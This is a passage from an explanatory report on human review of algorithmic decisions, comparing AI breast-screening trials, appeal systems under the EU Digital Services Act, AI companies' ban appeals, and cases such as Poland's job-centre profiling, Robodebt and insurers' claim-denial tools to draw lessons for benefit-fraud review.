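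*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 45,602 of an initial 50,000 women from two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. Some cases arose from readings by the original two human readers, and others from readings by the first human reader and the AI. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so they included interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening.

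| Share of cancers recalled | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Next-round cancers, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The figures before arbitration count a recall by either reader. The AI flagged many cancers years early, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. Overall, the arrangement with the AI was no worse than two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set, but it didn't find cancers noticeably earlier.

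The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman with cancer. They had better grounds for this than it might seem, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's position, the AI had pointed entirely to the wrong place. The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, so always following the AI would have sent far more healthy women for tests.

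The increase in arbitration depended heavily on each centre's existing rule for when to arbitrate. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

### Whether the adjudicator should know which verdict is the machine's

The arbitrators in London could tell which opinion came from the AI because it appeared as boxes on the images, while the human reader's opinion was on paper. Evidence from Sweden suggests that knowing the source can lead people to discount good advice.

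In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists held a consensus discussion about each flagged mammogram. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* adds that they recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists and 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

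For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, the discussions led to about 46 recalls and 10 detected cancers, compared with about 142 recalls and 5 detected cancers for every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged. A stricter standard for the AI's flags would by itself make cancer more common among the women recalled, but it can't explain why the AI's flags led to more detected cancers in total. The radiologists therefore seem to have dismissed the AI's flags too readily, accepted each other's too readily, or both. Nobody yet knew how many cancers were among the flags they dismissed.

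Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from an experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms, which showed a first reader's marks. The experiment randomised whether the marks came from an AI or a human and whether the radiologist was told which. Radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when told and 13.6% when not told. These figures combine AI and human first readers, so they don't isolate the effect of the AI label.

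The radiologists were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as an equally wrong one from a human. Most of this came from removing the AI's false alarms, but their extra scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI marks. The experiment was small, and the radiologists checked one set of marks rather than choosing between two verdicts, but it is the only one of these studies that randomised the label.

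Labelling the AI's opinion can help an arbitrator as well as bias her. In a survey after the London study, 12 of 21 readers said that the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many harmless calcium deposits, and 12 said that it was unreliable when earlier images were available, which it did not analyse. An arbitrator who knows this can look for those mistakes, but the label helps only if she doesn't also give less weight to the AI's opinion where it is sound.

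For benefit decisions, it is probably better to leave the verdicts unlabelled by default, so that the adjudicator doesn't know which came from the reviewer and which from the model. Radiologists can learn from biopsies and later cancers when an AI tends to be right or wrong, but a benefit adjudicator rarely finds out which verdict was correct. For her, the label may add little beyond her existing feelings about computers. Without it, she has to compare the reasons, and she can't side with a colleague out of loyalty or with the model out of respect. The agency can still use what it knows about the model's weaknesses by turning them into questions for every case, such as "Does any record explain an absence from the flat?"

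Whoever settles the disagreement should see the two verdicts in random order and in the same format, with the proposed decision, the document that supports it and one sentence of explanation. Removing the word "AI" does not hide the source if one verdict is a fluent paragraph about electricity consumption and the other reads "Discharge letter covers whole period".

Even hiding the source of each verdict fails if every case comes from the model's flags, because the adjudicator will soon realise that "stop payments" is always the model's verdict. She needs to see other disagreements, including some between two human reviewers. Once she has locked her decision, the agency can reveal the sources so that staff still learn where the model tends to go wrong.

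The adjudicator should also read the file before she sees either verdict, for the same reason that the reviewer judges the case before seeing the algorithm's verdict. She can then see both verdicts and the reasons for them, because without them she would only be adding a third opinion.

### Alerts that appear after the human reading

Some screening programmes hold back part of the AI's output until a person has reached a conclusion. The largest test is a German study known as PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe two features with quite different timing:

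1. Before anyone reads the images, the software tags the examinations it considers very unlikely to show cancer as "normal". Radiologists can see this tag in their list of cases.
2. For the examinations it considers highly suspicious, the software says nothing at first. If the radiologist reads one of them as unsuspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appears and marks the suspicious area.
3. The radiologist accepts or rejects the alert. A suspicion from either of the two radiologists who read each case leads to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

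The safety net therefore appears only after the radiologist has made a judgement, but the "normal" tag appears before. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only cancers found later will show whether they were right.

The "normal" tag is more likely to cause automation bias. Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000, while the control group found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. These cancer counts are too small to establish that the tag caused missed cancers, and some control-group radiologists had also seen the tag.

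Comparing the groups is difficult because radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI. Some read the "normal" cases with it and then switched to other software for the rest, so the AI group contained more women who were unlikely to have cancer. The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the chance that it would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it "normal". They then gave most weight to the examinations that could easily have been in either group.

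| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted gain in cancers found was 17.6%, and a gain persisted under several other methods of adjustment. The recall result depends more on the adjustment, which turned a clearly higher rate into a slightly lower one. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

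*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation in which the usual two readers and any arbitration finished before anyone saw the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommended a recall and the humans had decided against one, two or three experienced readers reviewed the case. They reviewed 1,345 such cases among 10,889 women, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Four of those cancers had already gone through ordinary arbitration without a recall.

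These late alerts let the AI catch what people miss without influencing their first reading. But they address only one type of mistake. If a benefit agency copied them, an alert would appear whenever a reviewer was about to continue suspicious payments, but never when she was about to stop an honest claimant's money. To protect the woman who was in hospital, the alert would have to appear after a "stop payments" verdict and point the reviewer to evidence against it, such as an unread discharge letter.

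### The MASAI trial and the case against blinding

The strongest evidence against insisting on blinding comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammograms, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every case without AI.

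Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. These results are strong evidence that visible AI output does not always make experts worse at their job.

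The university's headline about fewer missed cancers is a little stronger than the trial supports. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a rate ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of showing that the rate was not unacceptably higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate was lower. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

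MASAI compared a whole AI package with no AI. It had no third group in which radiologists judged first and saw the AI's marks afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether blinding would have made the package better or worse. It does show that a screening programme with a strong model can get good results without blinding. But MASAI didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, which is what the benefit agency most needs to know.

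In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. When they could see the AI's output, their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. The AI alone had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 69%, so the radiologists moved towards it on both measures. This trade-off may be different in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

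### Tasks where the truth rarely comes out

A screening service can find out fairly reliably whether its decisions were right. Biopsies settle most suspicious recalls, and cancers diagnosed later reveal many of the misses, though this takes years. Of the 93 cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed, 80 were found only after the original screening. Without the 39 months of records, the arbitrators would have seemed right to overrule the algorithm in those 80 cases.

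A benefit agency gets much poorer feedback on its decisions. A claimant who unfairly loses her payments may appeal or may simply give up, and a successful fraudster will not report the error. The agency could copy the MASAI arrangement exactly and have no way of knowing whether it had reproduced MASAI's results. This is a strong reason not to treat the trial as justification for showing reviewers the score first.

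The evidence about copying applies better to benefit decisions, because it doesn't depend on knowing who had cancer. Wherever only disagreements go to an adjudicator, she will see fewer cases if reviewers follow the model. Breast screening studies can't show how large that effect would be among benefit staff, who have different training and usually far less practice than a reader who examines thousands of mammograms a year.

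Independent judgements are also more valuable when the truth is hard to find. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Blinded English readers disagreed about 3.57% of women, so on average they were wrong about at least 1.8%. Unblinded readers disagreed about 3.37%, but if some of them were copying, the lower rate doesn't show that they were more accurate.

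Kelly and colleagues found another use for independent readings when they ran the AI silently at two London services. They had set its threshold for recall using data from years earlier. After about two weeks, it was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team noticed the gap and adjusted the threshold long before cancers diagnosed later could have revealed a problem. The human readers had not seen the AI's output. If they had seen and followed it, the gap would have been smaller and harder to notice.

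Recall, the cautious outcome in screening, also differs from stopping payments because a recalled woman has more tests before anyone treats her for cancer. The benefit agency can also investigate further before it acts. While a case is in dispute, it can keep paying, ask the claimant where she was during those ten weeks and give her answer to the adjudicator. The adjudicator then has evidence that neither the reviewer nor the model had, and an honest claimant loses no money while she waits.

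## Composing and staffing the review queues

If a queue contains only flagged claims, reviewers can tell that the model flagged every claim they read, even if the agency hides the score. Breast screening mostly avoids this problem because radiologists read the images of every woman who attends. A benefit agency can't read every claim, but it can mix some unflagged claims into the queue so that reviewers can't tell whether a claim was flagged just because it is there.

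### How unflagged claims change the odds

Suppose again that the model sends 1,000 claims to review and that 90% of its flags are correct. An experienced reviewer will know that roughly nine in ten of her claims justify stopping payment. Now the agency adds one unflagged claim for every flagged one. If 2% of the unflagged claims are also improper, the queue contains 920 improper claims among 2,000, or 46%. The reviewer also has twice as many claims to read.

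With *k* unflagged claims for every flag, the share of improper claims in the queue is

(*p* + *k* × *q*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

where *p* is the share of flags that are correct and *q* is the share of unflagged claims that are improper.

| Unflagged claims per flag | Improper claims in the queue | Files to read per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1,000 |
| One for every four flags | 72% | 1,250 |
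| One | 46% | 2,000 |
| Three | 24% | 4,000 |
| Nine | 11% | 10,000 |

The starting odds matter most when the evidence in a file is good but not conclusive. Suppose the reviewer finds a document that is four times as likely to turn up in an honest claim as in an improper one. In the flagged-only queue, she starts from odds of nine to one (90%) that the claim is improper. The document lowers the odds to 2.25 to one (69%), so she may well stop the payments. In the mixed queue, the same document lowers the probability from 46% to about 18%.

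The reviewer who ends at 69% is about right if nine flags in ten are correct, and a designer could fairly object that mixing the queue hides useful information from her. But her 69% already takes the model's flag into account, so if the agency treats her verdict as a second opinion, it counts the flag twice when she agrees with the model.

Mixing fails if reviewers can easily tell which claims the model flagged. Most unflagged flats use a normal amount of electricity, so a reviewer who sees ten weeks of near-zero use in the file of the woman who was in hospital will guess at once that the model flagged her claim. The agency can make guessing harder by drawing many of the unflagged claims from those the model scored just below its threshold, where odd meter readings should be more common. More than 2% of these claims will probably be improper, so the agency would have to recalculate the mix.

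The form of the file can also reveal that a case was flagged. The question in the redacted file was whether the woman was entitled to support between 3 March and 12 May, and those dates came from the model. Unflagged files therefore need a question about a period of similar length.

Reviewing unflagged claims helps the agency find fraud that the model missed, up to 20 cases in this example. But if the reviewer wrongly decided against just 5% of the 980 honest claims that the agency added, 49 people could lose their payments because the agency needed to hide which claims the model had flagged. The agency should therefore not stop payments on an unflagged claim until it has asked the claimant for an explanation and an adjudicator has agreed to stop them.

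### Why reviewers miss what they rarely see

Adding nine unflagged claims for every flag would make the queue look more like the agency's whole caseload. It would also make improper claims rare, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in experiments in which people searched a series of images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

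*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that other laboratory experiments have produced miss rates of 40% or more when a target appeared in at most one image in ten. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity probably explains only part of those rates, because a tumour or a hidden weapon can be hard to see however often it appears. But targets are very rare in these jobs. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

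People looking for several things at once can also miss more of the rarer ones. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, participants searched for specific objects and for anything in a given category. When the category targets were rarer, participants missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific objects. The category targets were harder even when both types were equally common, with error rates of 23% against 9%, but making them rarer widened the gap. A reviewer who mostly sees suspected empty flats may likewise overlook the occasional forged payslip.

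False flags make up only 10% of a flagged-only queue. If the low-prevalence effect carries over from images to files, the reviewer will tend to miss the hospital letters she is there to find. A queue made up mostly of unflagged claims would make her miss fraud instead. An even mix of flagged and unflagged claims gives a prevalence of 46%, close to the 50% at which Wolfe's participants missed few targets. But reading a discharge letter is not much like spotting a shape in a picture, so 46% is a sensible starting point that has not been proven optimal.

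The effect is hard to remove by other means. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, and this also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and notes that it affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners as well as volunteers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, that could explain why forcing people to slow down didn't help, since people whose attention has wandered may not use the extra time to search.

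Airports try to hold screeners' attention with *threat image projection*. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener either marks the bag as suspicious or lets it pass, and the software then shows that the threat was fictional. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than they would in real luggage alone. They also find out immediately when they have missed one, which rarely happens with real threats.

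A benefit agency could add invented files to its queue in the same way, provided that none of them could trigger a real decision. The files could also serve as *seeded cases*, which have a known answer and are used to measure how reviewers perform. Airports insert only threats, which suits a job where a false alarm delays a passenger by a few minutes. But Wolfe's bursts of targets also raised false alarms, so inserting only frauds could make benefit reviewers more suspicious of honest claimants. In a queue of mostly flagged cases, many of the invented files should instead contain an innocent explanation that a hurried reader would miss.

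### Separate reviewers for appeals

An appeals-only queue, like a flagged-only queue, reveals the first verdict even if the software hides it, because every appeal follows a decision against somebody. The agency can avoid this by sending appeals through the ordinary mixed queue as though they were new claims. A clerk adds any new evidence to the file but withholds the complaint letter. The second reviewer locks in a judgement on the facts before reading and answering the complaint.

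The person reviewing an appeal should not have made the first decision, since people cling to their own verdicts, and should not work under the person who did. The reviewer also should not report to the team that owns the model. Every successful appeal makes the model look worse, so a manager who answers for its accuracy has a reason to want fewer successful appeals.

A separate reporting line may not be enough if the reviewer still works for the same organisation. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

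Software should assign cases at random. If a supervisor gives the highest-scoring cases to the most experienced staff, those reviewers can infer that any case they receive scored high. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, quotes a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that it routes the conversations of users who plan to harm others to "specialized pipelines" with a small trained team. Threats of violence are a good reason to use specialists, but anyone on that team knows what the system suspects before reading the conversation. OpenAI could weaken the signal by also sending the team some less alarming conversations.

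The case for rotating reviewers is weaker and rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Someone who spends a year on one queue gets used to its mix of cases and may learn to recognise what the model flags. Moving staff between types of claim every few months would disrupt those habits and stop two reviewers from growing used to each other's verdicts. Reviewers would also lose some skill, so an agency with complicated rules might rotate them less often.

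### The complaint rule in the Digital Services Act

Social media platforms run much larger appeal systems than any benefit agency. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let users complain about decisions on their posts and accounts. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, give the user its reasons and tell them they can go to an outside dispute body. Article 20 also requires decisions on complaints to be made under "the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and bans purely automated ones.

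Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that "supervision" in Article 20 may allow people to oversee the complaint system at a high level without examining each complaint. Article 20 also doesn't require a platform to assign the complaint to a different moderator, or to hide the first decision from whoever handles it.

The number of complaints explains why platforms might prefer this reading. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the platforms' own reports, TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. Figures in Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) imply that it had about 3,700 human moderators for the region at the time, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators had examined every complaint, each would have had about 4,200 in six months, or more than 30 per working day, on top of their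 first reviews.

A complaint also needs to add new information. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to explain their objections or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the woman's discharge letter had been missing from her file, she would have had no good way to add it through an appeal like Meta's.

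### Reading the platforms' reversal rates

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

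A high reversal rate is not necessarily a sign of independent review. SHEIN's 93.5% might only mean that its first decisions were so poor that any second look would correct them. YouTube's 9.6% could reflect accurate moderation, appeal staff who defer to the original decisions, or many hopeless complaints, since YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same period.

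Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. Yet TikTok reversed nearly half of the decisions that users complained about. This could be because people with a good case are more likely to complain. It could also be because the staff who did the later checks saw the system's decision and deferred to it. The published percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation applies.

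Default rulings may make outside dispute bodies look tougher on platforms than they are. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that such bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, but some of these may not have been judged on the merits. Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, it found for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. It ruled against platforms in 88% of all its decisions, but in 59% of those where its staff could examine the content.

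The defaults are most common where users have the most to lose. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but obtained the content and decided the case in fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of those suspensions. Its staff don't answer to the platforms, so they are more separate than any internal team can be, but they can do little without the evidence. They also aren't blind to the platform's decision, because the dispute is about that decision.

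### Bans and appeals at AI laboratories

AI companies face a similar task when they police their users. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looks for violations with classifiers, programs that sort conversations by whether they seem to break a rule. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), these classifiers are versions of Claude. Anthropic also publishes worldwide counts of bans and appeals on its Transparency Hub. The table combines the editions from August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

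| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in early 2026, while bans rose almost eightfold. The detection system may have made more mistakes as it expanded, or the appeal reviewers may have become more willing to overrule it. The mix of bans may also have changed, since Anthropic bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries as well as for misusing Claude. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the latest period. The last two columns leave out wrongly banned users who didn't appeal, so 42,000 is not an estimate of wrongful bans.

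Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs and runs the detection. According to the company's help page for banned users, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the same team can investigate why it disabled an account. The team that owns the detector therefore appears to judge complaints about it too, which a separate reporting line is meant to prevent. The team may well have separate groups for the two jobs, but these descriptions don't show whether it does, or whether the person who handles an appeal sees the original reason for the ban.

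According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can then ban the user, escalate the case or dismiss it. Staff therefore see the primary evidence, but because the process as described starts with a flag, they also know that the system found something suspicious. The post also says that OpenAI will review appeals "to confirm the outcome". That wording doesn't suggest a fresh look, though one phrase in a blog post is weak evidence of how staff work.

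OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may review flagged content" and that the company "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. An OpenAI help page explains how to request a review of a warning, suspension or closure, but not who carries it out.

OpenAI also publishes less about the results. The headline counts on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, but not bans, appeals or reversals. Complaint data for EU users are in spreadsheets that accompany OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which warns against direct comparisons between services. Anthropic is easier to criticise because it publishes fuller counts, but that doesn't make its review worse than OpenAI's. To judge independence at either company, an outsider would need to know what reviewers saw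 before deciding and how often they caught wrongful bans.

### What mixed queues and separate staff cost

The most obvious drawback of an even mix of flagged and unflagged claims is that it doubles the reading. An agency that can't handle that many files can add one unflagged claim for every four flagged ones. This adds only 25% more files and still lowers the starting odds against a claimant from nine to one to about 2.6 to one.

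Extra files also mean longer waits. If supervisors move urgent flags to the front of the queue, their position reveals the model's verdict, so some unflagged cases have to move up too. If the agency keeps paying claimants while they wait, honest ones lose nothing, but dishonest ones are paid as well. Outside appeals are slower still. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. A credible threat of violence can't wait behind routine cases to keep the review blind, so it makes more sense to act on the flag quickly and have someone review the action independently afterwards.

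Privacy is the most serious objection at an AI company. Benefit staff already check ordinary claims, and claimants expect them to, but people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and fears. With an even mix, half the conversations that strangers read would come from users under no suspicion. Al-Sibai describes public anger at OpenAI for scanning conversations and reporting threatening ones to the police. Reading innocent ones to hide which conversations the system had flagged would be much harder to defend. Removing names helps only a little, because the text of a conversation often identifies its author.

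An AI company could instead use invented conversations, or real ones from users who have agreed to human review. Invented conversations don't intrude on anyone's privacy, but reviewers may learn to spot them. The company could also lower the classifier's threshold slightly and add the conversations flagged only at the lower setting. Staff would then read some additional private material, but only conversations that the classifier had scored as at least somewhat concerning.

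Separate appeal staff need the same knowledge as the first reviewers, so the organisation has to train and pay two groups of specialists. A small agency with two specialists in housing support can hardly put them in different departments. It could swap appeals with a neighbouring agency that applies the same rules, which would also keep the appeal reviewer out of the original team's reporting line.

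Outsourcing may be cheaper, but the EDPS notes that the subcontractors who moderate content for technology companies often work in poor conditions and have only seconds to assess a flagged post. Any reviewer, in-house or outsourced, who has only a few seconds per case has little choice but to go along with the flag.

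## Making an override no costlier to the reviewer than an agreement

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept the flag if disagreeing would cause her trouble. Suppose she has read the discharge letter of the woman who was in hospital and thinks the payments should continue. If she stops them anyway, the software closes the file, but if she continues them, she has to write a paragraph explaining why and get her supervisor to approve it. Continuing them also lowers her rate of agreement with the model, which her manager looks at in her annual appraisal.

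Managers usually have sensible reasons for each of these arrangements. They want to record why the agency departed from its system and to catch careless overrides, and the agreement rate is a performance figure that is easy to produce. But the arrangements make agreement the safe choice for the reviewer. If the reviewer overrides the system and the woman turns out to have lied, the override carries the reviewer's name. A reviewer who agrees and wrongly stops her payments can point to the score of 87, and she may never complain.

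### How sure a reviewer has to be

A small calculation shows how quickly these costs add up. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a flag is false. An override costs her some extra work, *w*, whether or not she is right. It also costs her *x* in blame if she is wrong. Agreeing takes no extra work, but costs her *y* in blame if the flag was false. If she cares only about these costs, she will override when

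*p* > (*w* + *x*) ÷ (*x* + *y*)

The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | *w* | *x* | *y* | How sure she must be that the flag is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts take the same work and carry the same blame | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Only overrides need a written reason | 2 | 10 | 10 | 60% |
| Also, wrongly stopped claimants seldom complain | 2 | 10 | 5 | 80% |
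| Also, supervisors excuse anyone who followed the model | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% |

In the last row she never gains by overriding, however clear the discharge letter is. Real reviewers also have consciences and professional pride, which make a wrong agreement worse for them, so few will behave exactly like this. Still, each practice discourages overrides, and a reviewer who is 70% sure that a claimant is honest will give different answers under the second and third rows.

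Requiring supervisor sign-off adds to *w*. So does a case quota, because extra time on one file has to come from another. Scoring staff by how often they agree with the model is worse than either, because it penalises correct overrides as much as mistaken ones.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that used 24 items of data about each unemployed person to assign them one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third profile, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Clerks could override the software, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later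 questioned a decision.

Clerks accepted about 99% of the tool's results, but probably not because they trusted it. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, similarly found from interviews, documents and statistics that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of national policy and the way their offices were run. Some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, much as the Catalan prison staff adjusted risk items to get the score they wanted. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category, and that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. A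 workaround lets the clerk help one person without the risk of an open override, but it also hides the mistake from the people who could fix the tool.

The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The labour ministry had presented the profile as advice, but it also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, and any override could look like a failure to do so. Clerks also had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

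*How Context Matters* argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It uses the Polish case to identify policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as other kinds of influence. Redesigning the screen may therefore not be enough to fix a review, because a clerk who has formed an independent judgement will still enter the computer's answer if her manager has forbidden her to enter anything else.

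Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The court did not base its ruling on the override rate.

### Robodebt and its targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing their tax office income records with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. The tax figure covered a whole year, and the scheme often spread it evenly across fortnights. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have been earning while on benefits.

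Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debts. The EDPS says investigations found that many employees processed debt notices without proper review, influenced by internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

A target for notices issued harms a review more than a target for cases closed. A target for closed cases gives a reviewer a reason to hurry, but she gets the same credit for either verdict. If managers count notices instead, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a file and finds that the person owes nothing gets no credit for it, so the target rewards one verdict even though nobody has told her which to reach.

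A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. Much of the problem was the scheme's income averaging, which individual employees had no power to change, so better targets alone would not have fixed it. An employee who checked every sum carefully would still have confirmed many debts that did not exist.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict and Cigna's PxDx

Two US disputes concern health insurers, and in both it's important to separate what journalists and plaintiffs have alleged from what courts have found.

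UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to averages, an employee who allowed one patient a longer stay would have had a reason to shorten another patient's.

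The families of two patients who had died sued that month. They alleged that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its prediction, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions and described it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

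The 90% figure, like the platforms' reversal rates, covers only decisions that people appealed, so even if it is accurate, it is not the tool's error rate. It does suggest that the people who first confirmed those denials missed errors that others later found.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described PxDx, a system that checks a patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which the insurer will pay for a given test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't listed, a Cigna doctor has to sign the denial. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

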